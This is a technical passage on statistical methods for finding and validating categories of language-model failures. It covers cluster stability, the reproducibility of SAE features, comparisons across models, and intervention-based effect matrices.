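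*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) illustrates the check by clustering 70% of a dataset, training a classifier to predict the cluster labels, and comparing its predictions for the remaining items with a separate clustering of those items. The two matched closely in one dataset but disagreed about two of the clusters in another. *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (Wycik, Tang and colleagues, 2026) automates this check and a second one, which clusters two overlapping subsamples and compares the labels of the items they share. For k-means, assigning each new failure to the nearest centre is simpler than training a classifier and avoids any bias the classifier might add.

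Data that form a single cloud, with no separate groups, can pass all these checks. If two samples of 1,000 numbers are drawn from the same standard normal distribution, k-means with two clusters splits each sample near zero. The two split points typically differ by about 0.06, so only 2% or 3% of the numbers change clusters, and the adjusted Rand index is about 0.9. Wycik and colleagues therefore treat stability as necessary but not sufficient.

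### When stability misleads

Some researchers choose the number of clusters, k, by picking the value that gives the most stable result. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), a review of the theory, explains why this can go wrong. It starts with an idealised k-means that always finds the partition with the lowest sum of squares. If one partition is best for the whole population, every large sample leads to nearly the same partition, and the instability falls towards zero. If several partitions tie for best, different samples lead to different ones, and the instability remains. Either can happen whether or not k is right.

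K-means can give stable clusters even when the number of clusters, k, is wrong. If the data has three tight groups and two of them are close together, merging the close pair always gives the lowest sum of squares, so k = 2 is stable. If the three groups are equally far apart, any two can be merged equally well, so k = 2 is unstable. Too many clusters can also be stable. If there are two groups and one is much wider than the other, k-means with k = 3 will keep splitting the wide one.

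Even with the right number of clusters, k-means can give unstable results if the groups have a shape it handles badly. Take two thin parallel strips of points, each 8 units long, with 4 units between them. A cut along the gap separates the strips correctly. A cut across the middle of both strips is wrong but gives the same sum of squares, so k-means with k = 2 may return either. If the strips were longer, k-means would return the wrong cut every time. The result would be stable and have the right number of clusters, but each cluster would contain half of each strip.

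The k-means algorithm used in practice starts from random centres and can get stuck in a suboptimal partition. Von Luxburg distinguishes two sources of instability. The boundary of one solution may shift slightly between samples, which she calls jittering, or the algorithm may jump between quite different solutions. She suspects that jumping matters more. Jumping can also reveal that k is too large. For example, with two well-separated, normally distributed groups, k = 3 and a sensible choice of starting centres, the algorithm splits one group in about half the runs and the other group in the rest.

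Jumping is a less reliable sign that k is too small. One of von Luxburg's examples has three groups and k = 2. K-means nearly always merged the same pair when the groups were equally large, but sometimes merged a different pair when one group held 60% of the points, even though the groups were in the same places.

Many people run k-means from dozens of starting points and keep the best result. This helps find a good partition, but it weakens the stability test further, because it brings the algorithm closer to the idealised version and can make a wrong k look stable. The agreement between individual starts is therefore worth recording too. Instability also rises with k in data that have no groups, so a fair comparison between values of k requires measuring instability on data simulated from a null model.

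Stability is therefore more useful for rejecting partitions than for confirming them. Von Luxburg advises against considering completely unstable solutions at all. The theory supports this advice, because high instability tends to mean that a boundary runs through a dense region. But the data can still contain groups when a partition is rejected, as the strips show.

### A hallucination taxonomy tested with 20 seeds

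Korun's three types of hallucination (drift, wrong region and missing combination) provide a well-documented example of a result that held up over many repetitions and then disappeared. Korun took these categories from theory rather than discovering them by clustering.

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) did not examine any hallucinations. It ran k-means with k = 40 on the fixed vectors that 11 models store for the words in their vocabularies. In every model, words were on average more similar to the centre of their own cluster than to the other centres. This would also be true of data without any groups, but Korun took it as evidence that the clusters were real and not artefacts of k-means.

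Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, next tried to produce the three types by writing 15 prompts for each and having GPT-2 small continue each prompt for 60 tokens. Drift prompts gave the model almost no context, such as "It is". Wrong-region prompts were ambiguous, such as "The bank announced record levels of". Missing-combination prompts combined technical terms that the model had probably never seen together, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene".

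Korun repeated the generation with 20 seeds. The cluster centres came from separate background data and stayed the same, so the experiment never varied the clustering seed. Korun measured the length of each token's vector and its similarity to the cluster centres, using both the fixed word vectors and the last-layer activations.

Missing-combination prompts gave the shortest activation vectors on average in 19 of the 20 runs. The difference from drift prompts (type 1 in the taxonomy) was significant in only four runs, and the difference from wrong-region prompts (type 2) was significant in only three. Drift and wrong-region prompts differed significantly from each other in at most three of the 20 runs on any measure, for either kind of vector.

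This result is weaker evidence about hallucinations than it may seem, because Korun did not check whether the prompts had produced the intended failures. The published samples give some reason to doubt that they did. After "The bank announced record levels of", GPT-2 wrote "deposits", which is the right sense of "bank". After "It is", it wrote about Thai crocodile feed, although under the theory drift should produce vague and generic text. The two types may fail to separate because GPT-2 small represents them alike, or because the prompts did not cause them. The shorter vectors of the missing-combination type could also be due to the rare and invented words in those prompts.

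### Why 900 tokens are not 900 observations

With 15 prompts per type and 60 tokens per prompt, Korun could compare either 900 tokens or 15 prompt averages from each type. When the test treated every token as a separate observation, wrong-region and missing-combination prompts differed significantly in their peak similarity to a cluster centre in 80% of the runs. With one average per prompt, they did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance. Across the comparisons in the activations, significant results were 4 to 16 times as frequent at the token level as at the prompt level.

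Tokens from one prompt are not independent. They belong to the same passage, share a subject, and each depends on those before it. If a prompt happens to lead GPT-2 into a passage about banking, that one accident affects all 60 vectors. Suppose that any two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ and that each prompt supplies m tokens. The variance of a type's average is then larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

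1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 60, even a modest correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 6.9. The 900 tokens are then equivalent to about 130 independent ones, and a test that assumes independence uses a standard error 2.6 times too small.

The same problem arises with one vector per answer if several answers come from the same question. Suppose 1,000 failures come from 100 questions, ten per question, and failures from the same question have a correlation of 0.5. Together they provide only about as much information as 180 independent failures. SigClust and the dip test also assume independent items, so an investigator could run them on one randomly chosen failure per question, and repeat this a few times with new random choices.

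### Why 20 seeds missed a narrow set of prompts

In the third paper, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, Korun whitened the activations and measured entropy, which here describes how evenly a vector's similarity spreads over the 40 cluster centres. With the original 15 prompts per type, entropy differed significantly between the types in 18 of 20 seeds. This was a prompt-level test, so it did not repeat the mistake of counting tokens. Entropy differed in the same direction between drift and missing-combination prompts in all 20 runs.

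Korun then added 15 more varied prompts for each type, and the share of significant seeds fell from 90% to 5%. Doubling the number of prompts should have made a real difference easier to detect, so a lack of data cannot explain the drop. Korun concluded that the original result was specific to the first set of prompts, which happened to differ along the few directions in which the activations vary most.

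The 20 seeds could not reveal this because every run used the same prompts. A new seed changes which words the model samples, but not a prompt's subject, length or vocabulary. If 15 prompts of one type happen to differ from 15 of another for reasons unrelated to hallucination, that difference will appear in nearly every run, so the 20 runs are closer to one test repeated 20 times than to 20 separate tests.

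A small calculation shows how little extra seeds can help. Let σₚ be the standard deviation between prompts of the same type and σₛ the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt. With P prompts per type and R runs, the chance variation in the difference between two types has a variance of

2σₚ²/P + 2σₛ²/(PR)

More runs shrink only the second term. If σₚ is 1 and σₛ is 0.5, one run of 15 prompts gives a standard deviation of 0.41. Twenty runs of the same 15 prompts reduce it to 0.37, while a single run of 30 prompts reduces it to 0.29 and requires generating only a tenth as much text.

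One result held on the larger set of prompts. In the whitened activations, wrong-region prompts had a higher peak similarity to a cluster centre than missing-combination prompts in all 20 seeds. The difference was significant in 60% of seeds (40% after correction for multiple comparisons). Peak similarity was also higher for wrong-region than for drift prompts in 17 of the 20 seeds, though the difference was significant in only 35% (15% after correction). Korun presents this as a first hint that drift and wrong-region hallucinations differ. But all 20 runs used the same 30 prompts per type, so the agreement between seeds is again weak evidence.

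A better design would draw prompts at random from a large pool, preferably written by several people, and repeat the whole analysis on sets that share no prompt families. The GPT-2 "keys" audit came closer by generating new prompts for each run, although they all followed the same kind of template.

### How far SAE features recur

Clusters built on SAE features also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. Training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary even if the model and the data are identical.

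*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measures how many features such SAEs share. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximise the overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it and its pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the direction that activates the feature and in the direction that it writes. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a convincing description of a feature does not show that it will recur in another SAE.

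Later work has reported greater stability, partly because it used different settings and measures. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features on Pythia-160M, with smaller dictionaries and the training settings that gave the most consistent features. This does not mean that 80% of the features recur. The average was also much lower for the rarest features (0.51) than for the most frequent (0.96).

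The largest comparison, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), used 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8%.

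Changing one training setting can also sharply reduce recurrence. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how many features SAEs trained on Pythia-70M kept for each vector, and trained three SAEs at each setting. The share of one SAE's features that had a match in both of the others was 64% when the SAEs kept 64 features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. A claim that SAE features are stable is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

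### What this means for clusters of failures

An investigator who has clustered failures by their SAE features should train several SAEs with different seeds, compute new features for the same failures, and cluster the failures again. The investigator doesn't need to match features across SAEs, because the adjusted Rand index compares only how the failures are grouped.

The partition may be more stable than the features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupied much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differed. For example, two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. Failures that are close together in the plane may then stay close under both descriptions, but this isn't guaranteed, because each SAE sets most features to zero, and which ones it keeps depends on its directions. If the clusters change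 with the seed, the investigator can cluster the vectors that each SAE reconstructs instead of the feature lists. If the clusters are stable for the reconstructions but not for the lists, this suggests that the instability comes from the SAE's dictionary.

*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks trained to solve physics equations, gives an example of a broader result that was stable even though individual features were not. Matched features from different SAE seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the study's measure of how localised the features' causal effects were stayed stable when the researchers retrained the physics networks.

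Cluster names are less stable than the clusters themselves, because people often name a cluster after its most active features, and another SAE may not contain them. Even a feature with a close match may behave differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed features from image-processing models and compared the effect with that of removing each feature's match from another SAE. The two effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and for none of the pairs in two control conditions that used random directions or shuffled matches.

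Clusters of rare failures are probably the least stable, because they may depend on features that are seldom active. Many unstable features also respond to surface details of the text. In the GPT-2 study, 39% of the unstable features had automatic descriptions that mentioned substrings, compared with 11% of the stable ones. If a cluster depends mostly on unstable features, it may be an artifact of the prompts' wording, the particular dictionary, or both.

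An investigator who can't retrain an SAE can still estimate which features would recur. Lim and colleagues predicted this from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. To their surprise, features with closer neighbours recurred more often. The investigator could then drop the features least likely to recur and cluster again. In GPT-2, removing unstable features barely affected how well the SAE reconstructed activations, so most clusters should lose little. If a cluster disappears, retraining the SAE is the only way to find out whether it was an artefact of that dictionary or a rare failure that the dictionary had barely captured.

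## Looking for the same categories in other models

Suppose an investigator has found two clusters of failures in Llama-3.1-8B that still appear with fresh prompts and new seeds, and wants to know whether Qwen2.5-7B has them too. The cluster centres can't be compared directly with Qwen's internal states, because the two models' vectors have different lengths and dimension 17 in one model doesn't correspond to dimension 17 in the other. The dimensions wouldn't correspond even if Llama were retrained from different random weights. Reordering a network's dimensions, along with all the weights that use them, leaves its answers unchanged, so training doesn't favour any particular order.

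The two models also fail on different prompts, so many failures in one have no counterpart in the other. An investigator can compare how the shared failures cluster in each model, map one model's activations onto the other's, or check whether the same intervention has the same effect in both. All of these methods can produce false matches.

### Failures that both models share

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 prompts. A fails on 400, B fails on 350, and both fail on 150. The investigator clusters each model's failures separately, so each of the 150 shared failures gets two labels, one from each clustering. The investigator then calculates the adjusted Rand index between the two sets of labels. The index compares only groupings, so the models' internal states don't need to share a coordinate system.

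The overlap of 150 failures is close to what chance would produce. If the two models failed independently, they would share about 400 × 350 / 1,000 = 140 failures. With the same failure counts on 5,000 prompts, they would share only about 28 by chance, and an overlap of 150 would be strong evidence that the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Say that each model divides the shared failures into two clusters of about 75, and that the labels agree on 123 of the 150, or 82%. The index is then about 0.4, far above chance, so something about these prompts leads both models to divide them in a similar way. But that could be the subject. If half the prompts are about code and half about history, and each model's clusters follow subject for 90% of them, the labels will agree on

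0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the prompts even if the clusters have nothing else in common. Among the code questions alone, the index would be close to 0.

Agreement on the 150 also provides no information about A's other 250 failures or B's other 200. If A had a third cluster of 60 failures and B failed on only three of those prompts, the comparison couldn't show whether B has a similar category.

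Shared failures also over-represent hard questions, ambiguous questions, and questions with a wrong answer key. If 50 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, two good models will often "fail" on those prompts together by answering correctly. Such prompts could make up as much as a third of the 150 shared failures.

The investigator could get vectors from both models for all 600 prompts by having each read the other's wrong answers. But B's activations would then show how B processes a mistake that A made, which may be quite different from how B makes its own.

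### Shared training data and shared mistakes

Models that fail on the same question often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agree more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when the models are more accurate.

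Two models may show the same categories of failure but produce them through different mechanisms. Suppose both were trained on thousands of web pages that repeat the same false claim. One might store the claim as a fact in its early layers, while the other retrieves both the true and the false version and selects the more common one in its late layers. Their answers would match, and their clusters might too, because both models learned from the same text which subjects belong together. But a repair to the early layers would work only in the first model.

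A partial control is to measure how often models in general give each wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, it counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. It then estimated the expected rate from each model's error rate and how often the remaining models' wrong answers coincided on the same questions.

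In the example, A or B fails on 600 prompts. If they give the same wrong answer on 90 of them, the observed rate of agreement is 90/600 = 15%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.14/0.61 ≈ 23% of these prompts. If other models give the same wrong answer half the time when both fail, the expected rate of agreement is about 11.5%. Most of the agreement between A and B therefore needs no explanation specific to that pair. The rest could come from training data that A and B share and the other models lack.

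### Translating one model's activations into another's

A linear map lets the investigator use failures that the models don't share. The investigator runs both models on the same large set of ordinary texts, puts A's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and B's vectors in the matching rows of Y, and uses regression to find the matrix W that brings XW closest to Y. The investigator then multiplies A's cluster centres by W, assigns each of B's 350 failures to the nearest mapped centre, and compares these groups with B's own clusters.

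This assumes that the chosen layers encode the relevant information in linearly related ways, and that a relation learned from ordinary text also holds for failures. Fitting the map also takes a lot of text. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a regression can usually reproduce Y perfectly even if Y is random noise, so the map's accuracy has to be tested on texts that weren't used to fit it.

Even an accurate map between two models' internal states can match clusters that are not shared categories of failure. The map will usually preserve the subject of a question, so if both sets of failures are clustered by subject, the clusters will correspond. Arbitrary divisions can correspond too. If each model's failures form a long cloud of points running from easy questions to hard ones, k-means may split both clouds near the middle, and the map will then match the halves.

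An investigator can match two models' internal states by training a shared feature dictionary, a single sparse autoencoder, on both models' activations for the same texts. Each feature then has one activity level but a separate direction in each model, and the investigator can cluster failures from both models together. This assumes that a feature with the same activity in both models has the same function in both. But training favours explaining both models with few active features, so it may merge unrelated computations that happen to occur on the same texts. Removing the feature from each model in turn would test whether it has the same effect in both.

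Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, matched groups of features by description instead. They clustered SAE features, not failures, by which texts activated them, and settled on 270 groups, or "parcels", in Gemma2-2B. A language model described each parcel. To find a parcel's counterpart in another model, they took the five parcels there with the most similar descriptions and had a language model judge how well their functions matched. On held-out sentences, the activity of matched parcels in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B was more strongly correlated than that of random pairs.

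This supports a partial correspondence, but random pairs are an easy baseline. Two parcels described as retrieving geographical facts will both respond to sentences about geography, even if the two models process those sentences differently, while a random parcel will usually respond to a different subject. A harder baseline would pair parcels that respond to the same subject but have different described functions. Missing matches are also difficult to interpret, because Sun and colleagues used SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma2-2B but only three layers of Gemma2-9B.

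They also report two internal routes to hallucination. A parcel named Country Identification was more active during false answers than true ones on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but more active during true answers on NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions. Each route coincides with one dataset, so the two categories come from the choice of datasets, and differences between their questions could explain the result. Clustering hallucinations from both datasets together would test whether any failures on NQ-Open follow the TruthfulQA pattern. Sun and colleagues trained and tested their hallucination detector separately for each model and dataset, so its success in several models doesn't show that they fail in the same way.

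### Comparing responses to the same intervention

If changing one component repairs the failures in cluster 1 but not cluster 2, and this holds in both models, the cluster 1 failures in the two models plausibly share more than a topic. However, it is hard to decide which components count as the same across models. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) found that the best layer for detecting hallucinations depended on the task and the model. For summaries, the best depth differed notably even between two sizes of Llama 3. Matching layers by number, or by fraction of total depth, could therefore compare unrelated stages of processing.

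Some patterns are broad enough to avoid this problem. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes models whose middle layers lean towards a wrong answer before later layers correct it, and tests this by transplanting activations in 17 models. The paper counts layers from 25% to 90% of the network's depth as middle layers, so two models could both show the pattern at quite different depths.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven models counted the items in the same 1,300 lists, each 3 to 15 items long. Its categories come from the models' wrong answers rather than from clusters of activations. Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. With common English words, Qwen was right on every list of ten items but on only 5% of lists of eleven. Llama models mostly counted too low, and OLMo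 favoured a few mid-sized numbers. In all seven models, a probe on the activations recovered the true count for 85% to 96% of the wrong answers.

Qwen and Gemma made the same error on the same prompts, but the same repair worked less often in Gemma, a difference that matching the models by behaviour alone would have missed. The researchers multiplied the output of a late MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) by −0.5. This corrected 20% of held-out odd-length failures in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma.

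Another intervention, steering with the average activations for each count, would have made the three models look alike. It could correct between 28% and 43% of such errors in each model, but in Gemma it also cut accuracy on lists it had previously got right from 100% to 35%. An intervention strong enough to change almost any answer can make unrelated faults appear to match, so the investigator has to check what else it changes. Even the MLP repair was imprecise, fixing 84 answers in Qwen and breaking 182.

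The weak effect in Gemma doesn't prove that its mechanism is different, because the same kind of fault might be in another component or spread over several layers. Mistral-Small-24B, from a third family, also did much worse on odd lengths. The MLP change corrected 28% of its errors, although the researchers had predicted almost none.

The two models also need the same measure of where a fault lies. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, studied failures caused by typos and similar noise, and compared three ways to decide which layer is responsible:

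- Sensitivity: how far the noise moves the layer's activations.
- Causality: how often restoring the clean activations at that layer recovers the right answer.
- Repair: how much a small trained adapter at that layer improves accuracy.

These are three measures of location, not three kinds of failure, and they pointed to different layers. Restoring activations met the researchers' standard of reliability in two of the five models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. In those two, layers with high sensitivity tended to have low causality, with correlations from −0.72 to −0.88. Neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. Still, if one team locates a fault by sensitivity in model A and another by causality in model B, the two locations may differ even if the fault is the same.

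### Which models to compare

The comparisons below run from the narrowest claim to the broadest. Finding the category is stronger evidence for it later in the list, where failing to find it is also less damaging.

1. **Retrained copies with different training seeds.** These share their architecture, data and training procedure. A category that appears in one copy and not in the others depends on an accident of that training run. Retraining is expensive, so this test is usually practical only for small models.
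2. **Different sizes within a family.** These usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data, but they differ in capacity and in which questions they fail. Agreement shows that the category doesn't depend on one size.
3. **Different families.** Agreement here makes it less likely that one developer's architecture or training methods created the category. Shared web text remains a likely explanation.
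4. **Models trained on different data.** Agreement between models with little training text in common would be the best evidence that a category arises from the task or from how such networks learn. Such models are hard to find, because developers draw on much of the same web text and sometimes train models on other models' outputs.

Models from the same family can fail differently. Gemma 2-27B tended to turn odd counts into even ones, but Gemma 2-9B did not. On longer lists, Gemma 2-9B kept returning the same mid-sized number, which happened to be correct for some odd lengths. By contrast, a version of Qwen 32B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same gap between even and odd lengths as the ordinary version (39 percentage points, compared with 40). Counting those two Qwen models as independent confirmations would be a mistake.

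Model size can also change how strongly a pattern appears. Labiosa and colleagues found that noise had its largest effect in the early layers of Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, and much of that effect then faded. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the effect mostly grew towards the output. They treat these as two regimes, but within Qwen2.5 the ratio of late to early disturbance rose with size, from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. With only three sizes, it is hard to tell whether the regimes are distinct or lie on a continuous scale. The regimes also describe whole models, so they cannot sort an individual model's failures into categories.

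### Committed and persistent failures

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose that many reasoning models fail in the same two ways, either by committing to a wrong path early or by remaining uncertain throughout. They defined both categories in advance, and their evidence is each model's uncertainty about the tokens it writes, not its activations.

For each combination of model and dataset, they trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from the uncertainty in the first 128 tokens of the reasoning, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. They compared the best of these early classifiers with one that used the full reasoning. If the early classifier did better, they called the combination committed, on the theory that later tokens only added noise. If the full-reasoning classifier did better than every early one, they called it persistent. Of the 23 combinations,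 14 were committed and nine were persistent.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations. Fourteen of these were "committed" combinations, which they had defined as those where the early classifier did better than the full one, so these could hardly have failed the test. Choosing the best of several early cut-offs also makes the early classifier more likely to come out ahead by chance. In most of the 14, the confidence interval for the difference between the classifiers included zero. The other six successes were persistent combinations, and the remaining three persistent combinations showed practically no difference.

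Both patterns appeared in several model families, and neither was specific to one model or dataset. GPT-OSS-20B was committed on competition maths and programming but persistent on grade-school maths and graduate-level science. On the science questions, three models were committed and three were persistent.

A label for a whole combination doesn't show how any one answer went wrong, because a "committed" combination may contain many failures in which the model stayed uncertain. To label individual failures, an investigator could cut each failed answer off partway, have the model continue it 20 times, and count how often it reaches the same wrong answer. The investigator could then compare two models' labels on the failures they share, as with A and B.

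### Hallucination signals across languages and domains

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested whether signs of hallucination inside a model carry over to another language or dataset. They used six models that handle both Arabic and English. For each answer, they recorded the token probabilities and how much the activations and attention patterns changed between layers. They then trained a small network to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones, using labels from GPT-4o. They did no clustering, and "hallucinated" was a single category they chose in advance.

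The table gives the AUC for three of the models on TruthfulQA questions in English and an Arabic translation.

| Training → test language | Phi-4-mini | Aya | Silma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic → Arabic | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| English → Arabic | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| English → English | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Arabic → English | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

In Phi-4-mini, the detector scored about the same on each test language whether it was trained on English or Arabic. In Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector did worse than guessing when tested on the language it wasn't trained on. Aya's detector transferred much better from English to Arabic than the reverse. Transfer between two Arabic datasets also varied. Detectors trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.55 to 0.86 on HalluScore, a harder set of questions, and those trained on HalluScore scored 0.44 to 0.74 on TruthfulQA.

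Alansari and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same model. Their results show that a signal can work across languages in one model and be specific to a language in another, but they don't show that any two models share a signal. Their measurements would be better than raw activations for training a detector on one model and testing it on another, because the amount of change between layers doesn't depend on how a model orders its dimensions. The investigator would still have to account for models having different numbers of layers.

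How general a signal seems also depends on what researchers measure. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that different neurons predict hallucination in different domains of knowledge. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found that attention behaved differently during hallucinations in different models, but that all the models examined showed weaker sharing of information across the context. Two models can therefore differ in their neurons but fit the same broader description, so researchers who claim that models share a category should specify the level at which they share it.

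### When only one model has the category

A category found in only one model can still be real, because training may have caused a fault in that model alone. It could also be an artefact of the analysis, caused by a poor choice of layer, chance variation in the learned dictionary or a narrow set of prompts.

To tell them apart, the investigator can keep the same model and change the analysis. A local mechanism should reappear with new prompts, a retrained SAE and other reasonable settings, and intervening on it should change the failures. Gemma 2-9B's tendency to return one mid-sized number may be such a mechanism because it appeared across many lists, though Ait Hou and colleagues did not look for its cause. Korun's entropy result disappeared in the same model when the prompts became more varied, so comparing it with other models would not have been useful.

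Model B may also have the category even if the investigator doesn't find it. If the category accounts for 5% of failures, B's 350 failures would include about 17 cases, which k-means could easily absorb into a larger cluster. Or B may answer the tested questions correctly but have the same weakness on harder ones. Before concluding that B lacks the category, the investigator should write prompts designed to trigger it, collect a few hundred new failures from B, and search several layers.

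## Intervening on one category and watching the others

Two clusters of failures can lie far apart, owe nothing to topic, and recur across prompts and models without having separate causes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a toy network that is small enough to check by hand. It copies its input x into the first and third of three hidden units, leaves the second at zero, and calculates its output as

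y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit, h₁, holds a copy of the input, so a probe could read the input from it without error. But changing h₁ never changes the output, because its weight is zero. Two clusters of failures may likewise differ along directions that have no effect on the rest of the language model.

Separate clusters may also share a fault. If a model loses track of quantities in the same way in word problems and in tables, k-means may separate the two because their activations will differ, even though one repair would fix both. Directions at right angles don't guarantee separate causes either. In the medical study, Liu cites a proof by Wollschläger and colleagues that intervening on one such direction can still affect another.

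To find out whether two categories have separate causes, the investigator has to change something inside the model and see which failures go away.

### The effect matrix

The design has four steps.

1. On the discovery set, derive one intervention for each category and choose its layer and strength. A common choice is to add the direction that leads from the category's average activation to the average for correct answers to the same questions.
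2. Assign every failure in the confirmation set to a category, using its activations from the original run. Keep these labels fixed, because an intervention moves the activations and could change the label by itself.
3. Rerun every failure in the confirmation set under each intervention, and once without any. A model that samples its words will answer some of the questions correctly on a second attempt anyway.
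4. For each intervention and category, take the share of failures that the intervention corrected and subtract the share that the plain rerun corrected.

The results form an effect matrix. In a hypothetical example, the confirmation set has 200 failures in each of two clusters, one where the model loses track of a quantity and one where it lacks a fact. Rerunning the model without an intervention corrects 10% of the failures in each cluster. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention adds to that rate.

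| | Lost quantity | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention 1 | +30 | +2 |
| Intervention 2 | +1 | +25 |

This is a double dissociation, meaning that each intervention corrects one kind of failure and leaves the other unchanged. The term comes from neuropsychology, where one patient may lose a skill and keep another while a second patient shows the reverse. Both rows are necessary because, with the first row alone, missing-fact failures might be hard to correct by any means. The second row shows that they can be corrected.

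Now suppose the results had been these:

| | Lost quantity | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention 1 | +30 | +20 |
| Intervention 2 | +24 | +16 |

Both interventions help with everything. The first is 1.25 times as effective as the second, and lost-quantity failures are 1.5 times as easy to correct as missing-fact failures. Those two facts explain all four numbers, so the interventions may simply make the model more careful. An investigator who had tried only intervention 1 could have mistaken the difference between +30 and +20 for evidence of a separate mechanism. A useful summary is the advantage of intervention 1 on its own category plus the advantage of intervention 2 on its own:

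- first matrix: (30 − 2) + (25 − 1) = 52
- second matrix: (30 − 20) + (16 − 24) = 2

The small numbers in the first matrix should be interpreted as carefully as the large ones. With 200 failures per cluster, the +2 has a standard error of about 3 points if the two runs are independent, so the true effect could be anywhere from −4 to +8. The investigator should decide in advance how much the other category can change and still count as unaffected.

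Negative numbers off the diagonal are a warning sign. Suppose a model stops reasoning too early on some questions and too late on others. Making it stop sooner corrects the second kind of failure and worsens the first, and making it stop later does the opposite. The summary score would be even higher than 52, even though a single setting controls both failures. A double dissociation requires off-diagonal effects near zero on behaviours that the intervention could have changed. If a behaviour never occurs before the intervention, for example, no intervention can make it rarer.

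### Random directions, strengths and side effects

Any large enough push will change a model's answers, so the investigator should also try pushes in random directions that change the activations by the same total amount. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) suppressed three SAE features of Qwen3-1.7B at once, each with a strength of 500. The three directions were nearly at right angles, and their sum had a length of 1.91, so the total push was about 955. The paper therefore compared it with random pushes of 1,000.

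All three features seemed to concern philosophy and the model's own nature, but suppressing them together damaged answers about tomato soup and flat tyres. In 7 of 72 answers, meaningless codes replaced the content of a recipe or list of instructions, but the layout remained. This happened in only 6 of 2,400 answers under pushes in random directions, and in none of the 360 answers produced while suppressing five other sets of three features, chosen to give a push of the same size. Suppressing those sets did other damage. The random pushes are a useful comparison, but they also did harm, reducing the variety of words in the answers to 0.65 of its usual level.

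Suppressing any one of the three features at the same strength left the recipes and instructions intact, probably because the other two compensated. Features that share a role can likewise each have zero effect in an effect matrix, so it is worth intervening on related features together before concluding that none matters.

The strength of the intervention can also change the conclusion. In another test, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a feature that seemed to represent disclaimers such as "as an AI". The table gives the share of answers containing a disclaimer when they asked the model about its identity.

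| Push along the feature | −1,000 | −500 | None | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

An investigator who tried only one strength would conclude that the feature causes disclaimers (at −1,000) or prevents them (at +1,000). At +500, the model replaced the disclaimers with musings about contemplation. The investigator should therefore fill in the effect matrix at several strengths, because interventions that are selective when weak may affect everything when strong.

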